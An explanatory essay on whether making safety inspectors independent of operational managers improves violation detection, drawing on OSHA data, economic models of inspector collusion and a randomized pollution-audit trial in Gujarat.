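# Separating safety inspectors from operational staff and its effect on detecting rule violations

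## What inspector independence means and how detection is measured

A safety inspector is anyone whose task is to find out whether people follow the safety rules in a hazardous workplace, such as a factory, refinery, hospital or nuclear power station. The firm, a contractor or the state may pay the inspector's salary. Operational staff do or manage the work and answer for its output and schedule. Many organisations keep inspectors separate from operational managers, reasoning that a person who answers for the schedule, or whose boss does, has a motive to overlook a fault that would interrupt it. This reasoning is plausible, but inspectors must also find the violations, and distance from the work can make that harder.

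A punch press drives a die through sheet metal. American workplace rules require a guard at the point of operation, where an operator's hand could end up under the die. Plants often break this rule, even after an inspector has caught them. In *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues followed manufacturing plants that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, had already cited. Inspectors cited the press-guarding rule again in 22.9% of 746 later planned safety inspections of plants previously cited for breaking it.

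Suppose an operator has taken the guard off a press because it slows the feeding of parts. In one plant, the inspector is a safety officer who walks the floor every morning, knows the operator, and sees the guard lying on a shelf. She reports to the plant manager, who needs the press running and also writes her appraisal. She may record the violation, or she may speak to the foreman and write nothing down. She may keep quiet without any corrupt deal, although economists have also modeled inspectors who make one. In a second plant, the inspector comes from outside twice a year, and the manager has no say over her career. She has little reason to keep quiet about a missing guard, but she may miss the violation because the press is idle that day or the foreman refitted the guard an hour before she arrived.

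### Degrees of separation

An inspector is structurally independent when operational managers do not appoint, pay, promote, direct or dismiss them. Most arrangements meet only some of these conditions. The inspector closest to the work is a colleague on the press team who checks guards between other duties and has the same foreman as everyone else. A separate safety unit inside the firm does not answer to that foreman, but it shares an employer with the press shop, and its independence depends largely on how far up the firm their lines of command meet. An outside contractor has no boss in the plant, but a plant that chooses its contractor can choose a different one next year. The plant loses that power if a regulator or an insurer assigns the contractor and pays the fee. A state inspector is the furthest removed, working for a body with no stake in the plant's output. State inspectors still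 choose what to record, and Van Loo (2019), in *Regulatory Monitors*, likens them to police officers on patrol because they decide when and how to enforce the law.

The international standard for inspection bodies, ISO/IEC 17020, has sorted them into three types by independence. According to the software vendor Cenosco, a Type A body is a third party, a Type B body is a separate part of an organisation that inspects for its parent, and a Type C body is part of an organisation with safeguards that divide inspection from other duties. The third edition keeps only Type A and "non-A", according to iTeh Standards' *FprEN ISO/IEC 17020*. In 2014, European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, wrote that a government inspectorate qualifies as Type A if neither it nor its staff design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain what it inspects. These conditions cover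 involvement with the equipment but not who chooses or pays the inspector, so on this test alone a contractor hired by the plant could count as fully independent.

Besides determining who employs the inspector, an inspection arrangement sets her access: what she may see, whom she may question, and whether she must give notice. For the punch press, access determines whether she can walk in unannounced, read the maintenance log and talk to the operator without the foreman in the room. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission permitted inspections of commercial power plants without advance notice as a result of the shutdown of the Peach Bottom plant, according to LegiStorm's *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, a summary of a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress. Inspectors may have less access in practice than the rules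 allow, because firms can make themselves hard to inspect. Heyes (1994), in *Endogenous Inspectability*, cites extensive anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere have done this to environmental inspectors.

Authority covers what the inspector may order or stop without operational managers' consent, including whether she can shut down a machine herself or only recommend doing so. The reporting line is the person or body that receives her findings and makes decisions about her career. A firm can change any of these terms without changing the others. For example, a safety officer on the plant's payroll may have the power to stop a machine, and a state inspector may have to announce her visit a week ahead.

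### The detection identity

The two plants differ at two separate points, and a simple identity keeps them apart:

recorded violations = actual violations × share seen × share of those reported

The product of the last two terms is the detection rate, the share of actual violations that the inspector both sees and reports. Accounting has long used the same split. In 1981, DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it, and *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this as one of the two most-cited definitions. Accounting scholars tie discovery to the auditor's competence and reporting to the auditor's independence. Structural independence therefore mainly affects the last term, the share of seen violations that are reported, while access, expertise and time on site mainly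 affect the share seen.

An inspector from outside a plant can see fewer violations than one from inside and still detect more, as an invented example shows. A plant has 100 violations. The inside inspector sees 80% of them and reports 30% of those, which puts 24 on record. The outside inspector sees only 40% but reports 90% of those, which puts 36 on record.

| Invented example | Actual violations | Share seen | Share of those reported | Recorded | Detection rate |
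|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 100 | 80% | 30% | 24 | 24% |
| Outsider, first round | 100 | 40% | 90% | 36 | 36% |
| Outsider, after the plant responds | 60 | 40% | 90% | about 22 | 36% |

The outsider's lead depends entirely on the numbers chosen. If the insider reported 45% of the violations she sees, she would match the outsider, since 0.80 × 0.45 is also 0.36. Given the share of violations each one sees, the outsider records more only if her reporting rate is more than twice the insider's. A firm that kept its safety officer on the floor every day but changed who she answers to, so that she reported 50% of what she saw, would have 40 violations on record, more than it would with the outsider. Whether real inspectors resemble any of these rows is an empirical question.

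The table's last row adds deterrence. Rules change behaviour partly because violators risk being caught. In the standard economic model, which Gary Becker published in 1968, a firm compares the cost of compliance with an expected penalty, which is the probability of an inspection times the probability that the inspector detects the violation times the fine. A higher detection rate raises that expected penalty. Suppose the plant responds to the outsider by cutting its violations from 100 to 60. She still sees 40% of them and reports 90% of those she sees, so she now records about 22, fewer than the insider's 24. Unrecorded violations have fallen from 76 under the insider to about 38, but a comparison of recorded violations alone would make the insider look like the better inspector.

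A change in "detection" can mean that an inspection arrangement has changed what inspectors see, how much of that they report, or how many violations there are to find. The detection rate covers only the first two.

### Why the records cannot settle the question

A researcher who has only the record book knows the left side of the identity but none of the terms on the right. Mendeloff and colleagues make this point about OSHA and other enforcement agencies, where violations come to light only when an inspector cites them. They also report a rare attempt to estimate what inspectors would catch. In a study published in 1984, Mendeloff asked a panel of inspectors whether an inspection on the day before an accident would have detected the violation involved in it. Their estimates were over 80% for machine guarding and 20% to 50% for most other rules. These are rough judgements about visits that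 never took place, but they suggest that the missing press guard is unusually easy to detect and that an inspector on a single visit is more likely to miss than find most kinds of violation.

The length and scope of a visit also affect detection. The median planned safety inspection lasted 3 hours at workplaces with fewer than 10 employees and 7.5 hours at those with 100 to 249, so an inspector at a large plant has far less time for each machine. About 71% of planned inspections were comprehensive, compared with 10% of those that followed a complaint.

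Such differences can change the measured rate of repeat violations. Mendeloff and colleagues studied how often plants break a rule again after being cited for it. They started from 23,499 inspections between 1992 and 2002 that had cited at least one of 91 common rules, and tracked the same plants for ten years. When they counted every later inspection, the median re-violation rate across the rules was 4.0%. The median rose to 7.6% when they counted only planned inspections by the right kind of specialist (safety inspectors for safety rules and industrial hygienists for health rules). The first figure was lower largely because it included visits in which nobody was looking for the violation.

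Other patterns in the same data seem to reflect how inspectors work more than how plants behave. Re-violation rates were higher for rules that former OSHA officials rated as more hazardous, although one would expect firms to take the most care over those hazards. The likeliest explanation, which Mendeloff and colleagues offer cautiously, is that inspectors look harder for dangerous violations. The label on a violation can also depend on what is easier for the inspector to prove. Of 942,193 recorded violations, only 3,636 were labeled as a plant's failure to fix an earlier one. Two veteran OSHA administrators explained that this charge requires proof that the plant never corrected the fault, and that inspectors may prefer to cite a "repeat" violation, which needs no such proof.

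Fatigue or the end of the working day may also affect the count. Toffel (2017) and a co-author analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited fewer violations with each successive visit of the day, and fewer when a visit threatened to run past their usual hours. The order of an inspector's visits presumably doesn't affect how clean a kitchen is. Konisky and Reenock, who study enforcement of the US Clean Air Act, treat recorded compliance as the joint product of a firm and an officer, who each have their own incentives. All of these problems affect any comparison of independent and dependent inspectors based only on violation counts.

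### Back-checks, random assignment and later outcomes

One way around the problem is a back-check, a second, independent measurement that tests whether the inspector's report was true. State inspectors visit every American nursing home that takes federal health-insurance money, and federal inspectors re-inspect a small number of these homes within two months. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2010) analysed 1,139 of these re-inspections from fiscal years 2002 to 2008. In about 14%, the federal team found at least one serious deficiency that the state team had missed, meaning actual harm or immediate jeopardy to residents. In about 70%, the state team had missed at least one lesser deficiency. State teams had also cited some serious deficiencies at too low a level. Including these cases, they had understated serious problems in 15.5% of the visits.

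State inspectors do not work for the homes, so the figures show that independent inspectors can still miss a lot. The figures give the share of visits with at least one missed violation, not the share of violations missed, so they are not detection rates. GAO also warns that the re-inspected homes were not a random sample and that the time between visits complicates the comparison. A neglected resident may have moved in after the state team left, so federal inspectors must judge, for each new finding, whether the state team should have cited it. Federal inspectors can also miss violations, and their back-checks do not reveal whether the first inspector failed to see a problem or saw it and left it out. To investigate the reasons, GAO had surveyed state inspectors and agency directors for a November 2009 report; 61% of the inspectors and 98% of the directors replied. Physical readings leave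 less room for judgement, and Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, used unannounced back-checks of pollution levels to test auditors in Gujarat, India.

Random assignment addresses a different gap in the record, the unknown number of actual violations. Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so plants with more injuries attract more inspections. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) point out in *Inside the Black Box* that this can make inspections look as if they caused injuries. If a lottery decides whether each site gets an independent or a dependent inspector, the two groups should start with about the same number of violations, and a difference in the first round of records then reflects the detection rate. By later rounds, deterrence may have changed the number of violations, and the counts can mislead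 again, as in the last row of the invented example.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%). This is good evidence that inspections prevent injuries, but the study did not vary whom the inspectors answered to, so it does not test the effect of inspector independence.

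Where no lottery exists, some researchers try to estimate violations and detection together. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, did this for more than a thousand Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections, using statistical models that allow for violations the inspector did not find. He studied how detection rates varied among inspectors and whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences at the plants. Such models can be informative, but they rely partly on assumptions to determine whether an inspector reported no violations because the plant had none or because the inspector missed them.

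The remaining approach is to measure later outcomes, such as injuries or product recalls. If the sites that one group of inspectors passes later have more injuries, those inspectors probably missed something. The main advantage of this approach is that later outcomes do not depend on what the inspector chose to record, although they may depend on what the employer chose to record, as with the injury survey that Mendeloff and Gray used. Outcomes also reflect more than detection. Mendeloff and Gray found that in manufacturing plants with fewer than 250 workers, inspections with penalties reduced injuries between 1992 and 1998. The largest effect was on injuries from exertion, such as lifting, which OSHA's standards do not address. They interpret this to mean that a penalty makes managers pay more attention to safety in general. An inspector may therefore prevent injuries unrelated to any violation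 she found, so a fall in injuries is not enough to determine how many violations she detected.

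## Economic models of inspectors who can collude with operators

Economists studying why an inspector would see a missing press guard and leave it out of her report have mostly looked at deals in which the plant manager gives her something for her silence. Tirole proposed the standard model in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), published in a journal the following year. He argued that coalitions inside an organisation can considerably reduce both supervisors' effort and communication between levels. Later models vary the number of inspectors, what they can prove and whether all of them are open to a deal, but keep the same basic roles of an owner, a supervisor and an agent who does the work.

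### The collusion condition

In the model, the agent knows how productive he is, but the owner does not. A productive agent can pass for an unproductive one and meet an easy target with little effort. Economists call his gain from doing so an information rent. The owner therefore hires a supervisor to find out how productive the agent is. *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) gives a simple version in which the supervisor either obtains proof of the agent's productivity or learns nothing. She cannot forge proof, but she can hide it. If she has proof that the agent is productive, he has a reason to offer her a side payment to hide it.

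The same steps apply to the punch press. The manager is the agent, the missing guard is the hidden fact, and the owner is whoever wants to know about it, such as the company's board or a regulator. The manager's stake is everything he would lose if the inspector reported the missing guard, including the fine and the output lost while the press is idle. Even without cash, he can offer the inspector a good appraisal, a better shift or praise to head office.

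Such favours are usually worth less to the inspector than they cost the manager. Suzuki, following Tirole's later work, assumes that a side payment costing the agent *t* is worth only *kt* to the supervisor, where *k* is at most 1. The manager will give up at most his stake, *S*, so the inspector can gain at most *kS* by keeping quiet. If she reports, she gains whatever reward the owner offers, *R*. The owner can therefore rule out a deal only if

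reward for reporting (*R*) ≥ stake (*S*) × share that passes as favours (*k*)

Suppose a manager stands to lose 100 if an inspector reports a violation, and any favour he does her is worth 60% of what it costs him. The owner must then offer her at least 60 to report honestly. If the owner offers only 45, the manager and inspector both gain from exchanging her silence for a favour that costs him between 75 and 100, since a favour costing 75 is worth 45 to her. Now suppose the inspector moves to an outside body, where the manager can neither appraise nor promote her, and the share falls to 10%. A reward of 10 is then enough, even though the manager has as much to hide as before. In this model, structural independence makes favours harder to pass on, which reduces the reward needed for honest reporting.

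Most inspectors earn a salary rather than a bounty for each violation, although a reputation for thoroughness may help their careers. Suppose that benefit is worth 20 per report, however serious the violation. An inside inspector who receives 60% of the value of any favour will then report violations with a stake of up to about 33 and hide the rest. An outside inspector who receives only 10% will report violations with a stake of up to 200. The inside inspector could therefore report many minor violations while hiding the ones that the manager most wants to conceal.

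The share *k* is hard to infer from an organisation chart. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort derive the losses in a side deal instead of assuming them. They find that these losses depend on the size of the stake, the accuracy of the supervision and the supervisor's aversion to risk. A heavier fine or a better measuring instrument could therefore change *k* even if the inspector's employer stays the same.

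Threats also fit poorly into the formula. A manager loses almost nothing by writing a bad appraisal, but the inspector may lose a promotion because of it. His promise to withhold it can be worth more to her than what he gives up, which would put *k* above 1 and the required reward above his whole stake. This is a good reason to remove a manager's power to appraise or dismiss the inspector, even where he has few favours to give.

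The manager can also make his deal before the inspection. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts a payment to stop monitoring. In the plant, an inspector might agree to walk the floor at lunch, when the presses are idle. She would then see a smaller share of the violations, and even an honest report would omit the ones she did not see.

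A reward large enough to stop an inspector from hiding violations may not stop her from agreeing in advance not to look for them. Suppose that half of her thorough visits uncover a violation, that the manager loses 100 if it is reported, and that favours are worth 60% as much to her as they cost him. A thorough visit also takes effort she values at 5. The owner pays her 60 per report, enough to stop her hiding anything she finds. A thorough visit then brings her 30 on average, or 25 after subtracting the effort. The manager expects to lose 50 from a thorough visit, so he can offer her favours worth up to 30 to her not to make it. To prevent this deal, the owner would have to raise the reward to 70. If looking took no effort, 60 would be enough. Bac and Kucuksenel likewise find that the owner can ignore advance deals if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

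### Checking the inspector

An owner who does not want to pay rewards can send someone to check the inspector's work. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) compares an internal auditor, who costs the shareholders nothing but may collude with the manager, with an external auditor, who costs money but never colludes. It shows that the best contract may combine the internal auditor with random checks by the external one.

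Take the inside inspector from the earlier example, who can gain favours worth 60 by keeping quiet and gets no reward for reporting. If a check exposes the concealment, she loses 300, perhaps because the owner dismisses her. Concealment stops paying when

chance of exposure × 300 ≥ 60

so the external check must expose concealment at least 20% of the time. This assumes that she keeps the favours after exposure. If she loses them too, about 17% is enough. A reward of 30 for reporting would halve the required rate to 10%, and separation that cut the favours to 10 would reduce it to about 3%.

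The 20% is the share of hidden violations that must be exposed, and the external auditor will not find everything that the insider hid. If she finds only 40% of the hidden violations in the inspections she checks, she has to check half of all inspections to reach 20%. An external auditor who knows little about presses may therefore be an expensive deterrent even if nobody can bribe her.

Kofman and Lawarrée also show that a harsher punishment for the manager can make collusion harder to prevent. In Becker's model, which has no corruptible inspector, a larger fine deters more. When the inspector can collude, a larger fine also raises the manager's stake, and so the favours he can offer. If the stake rises from 100 to 200 and he can pass on 60% of it, the favours rise from 60 to 120, and the external check must expose concealment 40% of the time instead of 20%. The owner could bring the required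 rate back to 20% by doubling the inspector's penalty to 600. Kofman and Lawarrée find that the maximum expected deterrence is undesirable even if punishments have no upper limit and audits cost nothing.

*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) assumes that every supervisor is open to a bribe and that the owner sends two at once. Both learn the fact the manager wants hidden, with no error, and report separately. If their reports differ, the owner punishes the one who hid the fact and rewards the one who revealed it. If hiding the fact is worth 100 to the manager, he can offer each supervisor at most 50 because he must bribe both, even if no value is lost in paying the bribes. When the penalty and the reward are both above 50, each supervisor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. Their reports then agree and neither collects the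 reward, so the owner's only extra cost is a second wage.

That wage may be why such arrangements are uncommon, and Kofman and Lawarrée ask whether an owner could save money by sending the second supervisor only some of the time. In their model, the owner can stop collusion this way by sometimes telling the second supervisor that she is second, without letting the manager know whether he has done so. A second supervisor who knows her position can collect a reward by exposing the first, so she asks for a larger bribe than a manager who has already bribed the first would find worth paying. The method fails if the owner always tells the supervisors who came first, or if he never tells them.

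The mechanism requires that the two supervisors cannot talk to each other, and collusion becomes more likely if the same people meet repeatedly. Kofman and Lawarrée think it reasonable to assume that supervisors cannot communicate in governments and large corporations, which can draw on many supervisors. This assumption seems much less realistic for a specialised industry with only a few qualified inspectors.

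Many inspectors would refuse a bribe even without a reward. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) models an owner who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and so must reward both for refusing bribes. If nine inspectors in ten would report a violation anyway, a reward of 60 costs the owner 600 for every ten reports and gains only one report. It may be cheaper to tolerate some collusion, although the dishonest auditors then weaken deterrence. In safety work, whether to tolerate it depends on the harm that the one lost report would have prevented.

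### Dividing supervision between two bodies

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, also assume that every regulator might collude, but in their model each one has only part of the information. They show that dividing tasks and monitoring between regulators can reduce each one's discretion and protect against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Kofman and Lawarrée, describing an earlier paper by Laffont and Martimort, explain that information brings increasing returns to side deals, meaning that a regulator who knows twice as much may be able to get a bribe more than twice as large for staying silent.

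An invented example shows how dividing inspection can help. Suppose a press has no guard and its emergency stop has been disconnected. Either fault alone would cost the manager 30 if exposed, but both together would cost him 100, because the regulator would close the line. A single inspector who sees both faults can sell her silence for favours that cost the manager up to 100. If those favours are worth 60% of their cost to her, the owner must offer her a reward of 60 for reporting the faults to prevent this.

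If one inspector instead checks guards and another checks emergency stops, and neither knows what the other has found, the guard inspector cannot tell whether the manager has one fault to hide or two. To be sure he will pay, she can ask for no more than 30, and the same goes for her colleague. A reward of 18 for each inspector, or 36 in total, is enough to keep both honest. The saving arises only because the two faults together cost the manager more than the sum of what each would cost alone. If they cost him only 60 together, a reward of 36 would also be enough for the single inspector.

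The example depends on cautious inspectors. An inspector willing to gamble could ask for 70, which the manager would pay if the second fault existed and he expected the other inspector to report it. Laffont and Martimort make the same restriction. Their result holds under different assumptions about the firm's preferences and the timing, provided that the regulators make only "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. The example would also fail if the two inspectors compared notes and demanded a joint bribe to stay silent. Unless someone above the inspectors combines their reports, nobody will learn that the press has both faults.

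*Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) presents a model in which having two regulators instead of one reduces the firm's information rent but also makes the allocation of resources less efficient. Martimort argues that governments may still prefer several regulators because they have trouble committing to their own rules, and separation makes those commitments firmer.

### Independence against knowledge

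The main objection to separating inspectors from operations is that inspectors lose knowledge of the work. An inspector who leaves the plant no longer hears which machine has been malfunctioning or which foreman skips steps. Suzuki describes a similar tension in Japanese companies, where shareholders elect an auditor who has access to much inside information but whose objectivity is in doubt. Many Japanese companies, including Toyota and Canon, have nevertheless kept this system and tried to improve it.

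Suzuki's model puts both sides of the trade-off into one expression. Let *p* be the probability that the supervisor obtains proof. Compared with having no supervisor, the owner's cost from the agent's secret falls to the fraction

(1 − *p*) + *pk*

The first term covers the rent that the agent keeps when the supervisor learns nothing, and the second covers the rewards that the owner pays the supervisor for proof. The owner therefore saves *p*(1 − *k*) of the stake, before paying the supervisor's wage.

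Suppose an insider obtains proof of a violation 80% of the time and receives 60% of the value of any favour the operator gives her. With a stake of 100, each discovery saves the owner 100 but requires a reward of 60 to match what she could gain by colluding, so the average saving is 0.8 × 40, or 32. An outsider obtains proof only 40% of the time but receives only 10% of a favour's value, so the average saving is 0.4 × 90, or 36. The outsider saves the owner slightly more, even though she obtains proof half as often. She would lose this advantage if she obtained proof less than about 36% of the time.

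How much knowledge the owner can afford to lose depends on how easily favours passed in the first place:

| Share of favours that reaches an insider who sees 80% | Owner's average saving with the insider | Share an outsider must see to match her, with favours passing at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32 | 36% |
| 40% | 48 | 53% |
| 20% | 64 | 71% |

An outside inspector who knows little about the operation can still be better than an internal one when inspectors and operators can easily exchange favours. If a firm already protects its safety officers well, an outsider has to know nearly as much as they do to be an improvement.

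These calculations leave out the harm that a violation can do. An operator can lose a hand in an unguarded press, and the manager's stake may be small by comparison. Suppose the owner values each discovery at 1,000 instead of 100, while the manager's stake remains 100. After the reward of 60, the insider is worth 0.8 × 940, or 752. The outsider is worth 0.4 × 990, or 396. The greater the harm, the more the owner gains by keeping the better-informed inspector and spending what is necessary to keep her honest.

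That conclusion holds only if the owner pays the 60. If the owner can offer at most 20 and has no external check, the insider conceals every violation with a stake of 100, so her knowledge is worth nothing to the owner. The outsider needs only 10 and still reports the 40% she sees. By this reasoning, separation is most valuable when nobody can reward, protect or check an informed insider. Otherwise, the loss of knowledge may well outweigh the gain in honesty.

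Better information can also hurt the owner. Suzuki considers an owner who rewrites the agent's contract whenever the supervisor reports. The agent expects this and will pay the supervisor up to his whole information rent to stay silent, so the owner has to reward the supervisor for reporting. The owner can keep that reward down by asking an unproductive agent for less output when the supervisor learns nothing, because this shrinks the rent. The more accurate the supervisor is, the less output the owner asks for in that case. If the owner keeps the original contract, greater accuracy never lowers that output.

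Extra visits do not necessarily make up for poor knowledge either. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, separates the frequency of audits from their accuracy. She finds that frequency makes no difference if the auditor is honest or can collude only by concealing evidence, but that both frequency and accuracy help the owner if the auditor can falsify evidence. By this result, more frequent inspections would help against an inspector who might invent a passing pressure reading, but not against one who could only leave a missing guard out of her report.

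### What the models leave out

All these calculations assume an owner who wants to know the truth. A regulator usually does, but a company's board may prefer to have no written record of a fault it cannot afford to fix. The inspector then gets no reward for reporting it, and moving her from the plant manager's command to the board's may change little.

The models also assume that the manager and the inspector can trust each other to keep an illegal bargain, so they probably overstate how often the two make one. On the other hand, most assume that the two have no history together. Mookherjee and colleagues (2020) point out that experts often have earlier connections with the people they assess, as regulators do with utilities and directors do with chief executives, and that economists have paid little attention to what this means for contract design. A former colleague may keep quiet out of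 loyalty, with no favour in return that an auditor could trace.

Rewarding inspectors for exposing violations can also encourage dishonesty. In their paper on two supervisors, Kofman and Lawarrée assume that a supervisor can falsify a report only with the agent's help, so she cannot frame or blackmail him. They remark that economists seemed not to have studied framing. They also keep the supervisor's reward below what the agent would lose by being exposed. If the reward were larger, the two could profit by exposing the agent together and sharing the difference. In a plant, for example, an operator and an inspector could agree to remove a machine's safety guard so that the inspector could report it.

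The models' largest omission for safety work is honest error. In the models, an inspector who has the evidence understands it and stays silent only when she gains from it. A real inspector may look at a worn cable and sincerely judge it safe. No reward for reporting will change that judgement, and a second, external inspector will expose the error only if she knows more or applies a stricter standard.

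Inspectors and operators can also gradually come to accept a fault because it has recurred many times without an accident, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan described at NASA. Nobody in such a case offers or takes a favour, so the collusion condition does not apply. An outsider might still notice the fault, but she would need to understand the work well enough to recognise it.

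## Experiments on who appoints and pays the inspector

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Until a reform in 2015, each factory usually hired and paid its own auditor. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of the eligible plants in two regions. A pollution auditor's job is similar to a safety inspector's, since the auditor checks whether a plant is within a legal limit and reports to a body that can punish violations.

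### How plants bought their audits

The Gujarat High Court created the audits because state inspections seemed to be failing to enforce the pollution limits. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, oversees about 20,000 plants. An auditor spent about a day at a plant in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

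The court foresaw conflicts of interest and added several safeguards. Each four-person audit team had to meet technical standards and renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

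Plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor, and many seem to have done so, judging by the prices. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants under the ordinary rules that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Textile plants were the most common kind in the trial, and a proper audit of one cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements. The cheap audits seem to be a real example of the supervisor in Bac and Kucuksenel's model who accepts payment for not looking. The board's officials considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

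### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the ordinary ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random from the certified firms that volunteered, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. This covered the average cost of proper measurements and left a small profit.
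- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

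These changes affect every term in the collusion condition and its extension to outside checks. Random assignment and central pay make it harder for a plant to reward a lenient auditor, back-checks make exposure more likely, and the accuracy bonus rewards honest reporting.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the ordinary rules. The auditors at these plants had not been warned that back-checks were possible, and the results did not affect their pay. This let the researchers compare the auditors' readings with the colleges' under both sets of rules.

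### What the auditors reported

The pattern is clearest for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in chimney gas. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary rules, auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range.

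The colleges did not find the cluster of readings just below the limit that the auditors had reported. They would have found it if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, or if the state had set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet, so neither of these honest explanations accounts for the cluster. The colleges also found more plants far below the limit than the auditors had. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to write down a narrow pass than to measure and document a very low reading.

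Similar gaps appeared across the trial's five water and three air pollutants. The first three rows of the table cover all eight and are based on the researchers' statistical estimates.

| | Plant chooses and pays | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Readings above the limit, back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Dust readings just below the limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
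| Dust readings just below the limit, back-checks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%, from 28.8% of readings to 5.4%. Some dishonesty evidently remained, since auditors under the new rules still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

If the back-checks are accurate, the table also shows the maximum share of violations that auditors could have detected. Under the ordinary rules, they reported 15.5 readings above the limit for every 44.3 that the colleges found, or at most about 35% of violations. Under the new rules, the maximum was about 86%. The true rates could be lower, because an auditor may have reported a violation where the college found none. The detection rate can rise because auditors start taking measurements and so find more violations, or because they stop altering the results and so report more of the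 violations they find. We cannot tell from the trial how much each change contributed.

Auditors arranged their visits in advance under both sets of rules, while the back-checkers came unannounced. A plant could have run its pollution controls for the auditor and switched them off afterwards, making an honest auditor look dishonest. This probably explains little of the 28.8-point difference under the ordinary rules, because plants under the new rules had at least as much reason to do it, yet the difference there was only 5.4 points. When choosing which plants to back-check under the ordinary rules, the researchers gave priority to those whose auditors also worked under the new rules, so the selection was not entirely random and the 28.8% may not be typical of all Gujarat's audits.

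Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new rules than when it worked for a plant that had hired it. The new rules therefore did more than attract honest firms. This comparison uses only the auditors' reports. When the researchers compared each firm's readings with back-checks, in a much smaller sample, the difference pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

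The trial is less informative about whether inspectors lose useful knowledge by being independent. Auditors under both sets of rules were outsiders who measured standard pollutants by standard methods, so they needed to know little about the particular plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where learning about a client takes longer, as with a company's accounts.

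### Which changes made the difference

The lottery assigned the new rules as a package, so the trial cannot separate the effect of randomly assigning inspectors from the effects of central payment, the higher fee or the back-checks. The sample was too small to test each part in its own group of plants.

Duflo and colleagues also doubt that any one part would work alone. If the board raised fees without checking the auditors' work, auditors could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If it checked the work but let plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. If it assigned auditors but let the fee fall below the cost of measuring, auditors would have little reason to take measurements.

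The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to isolate, because the bonus began a year after the other changes. Auditors under the new rules reported higher pollution than auditors at ordinary plants from the start of the first year, so the other changes seem to have worked without an explicit bonus. When the bonus began, their reported pollution rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations of the back-check readings, relative to the ordinary plants. This suggests that the bonus improved accuracy, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also drew new auditors at the start of the second year and showed auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, and either change could have contributed to the rise.

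The evidence on back-checks alone is more tentative. Under the ordinary rules, audit firms reported more accurately when a college had recently back-checked one of their clients, presumably because they realised that back-checks were now possible under those rules too.

The higher fee probably did not work simply by making auditors richer. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules had the extra income whichever plant they were auditing, but they were still more lenient to the plants that had hired them. The fee also may not have made them much richer. It was about 21,000 rupees above the average ordinary price, but if an audit had previously involved no visit to the plant and no proper measurements, adding both raised its cost by an estimated 26,000 rupees.

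The trial is therefore strong evidence that independence reduces false reports when combined with checks and adequate pay, but much weaker evidence that independence alone does so. A regulator that assigned auditors but never checked their work could not count on the same 80% fall.

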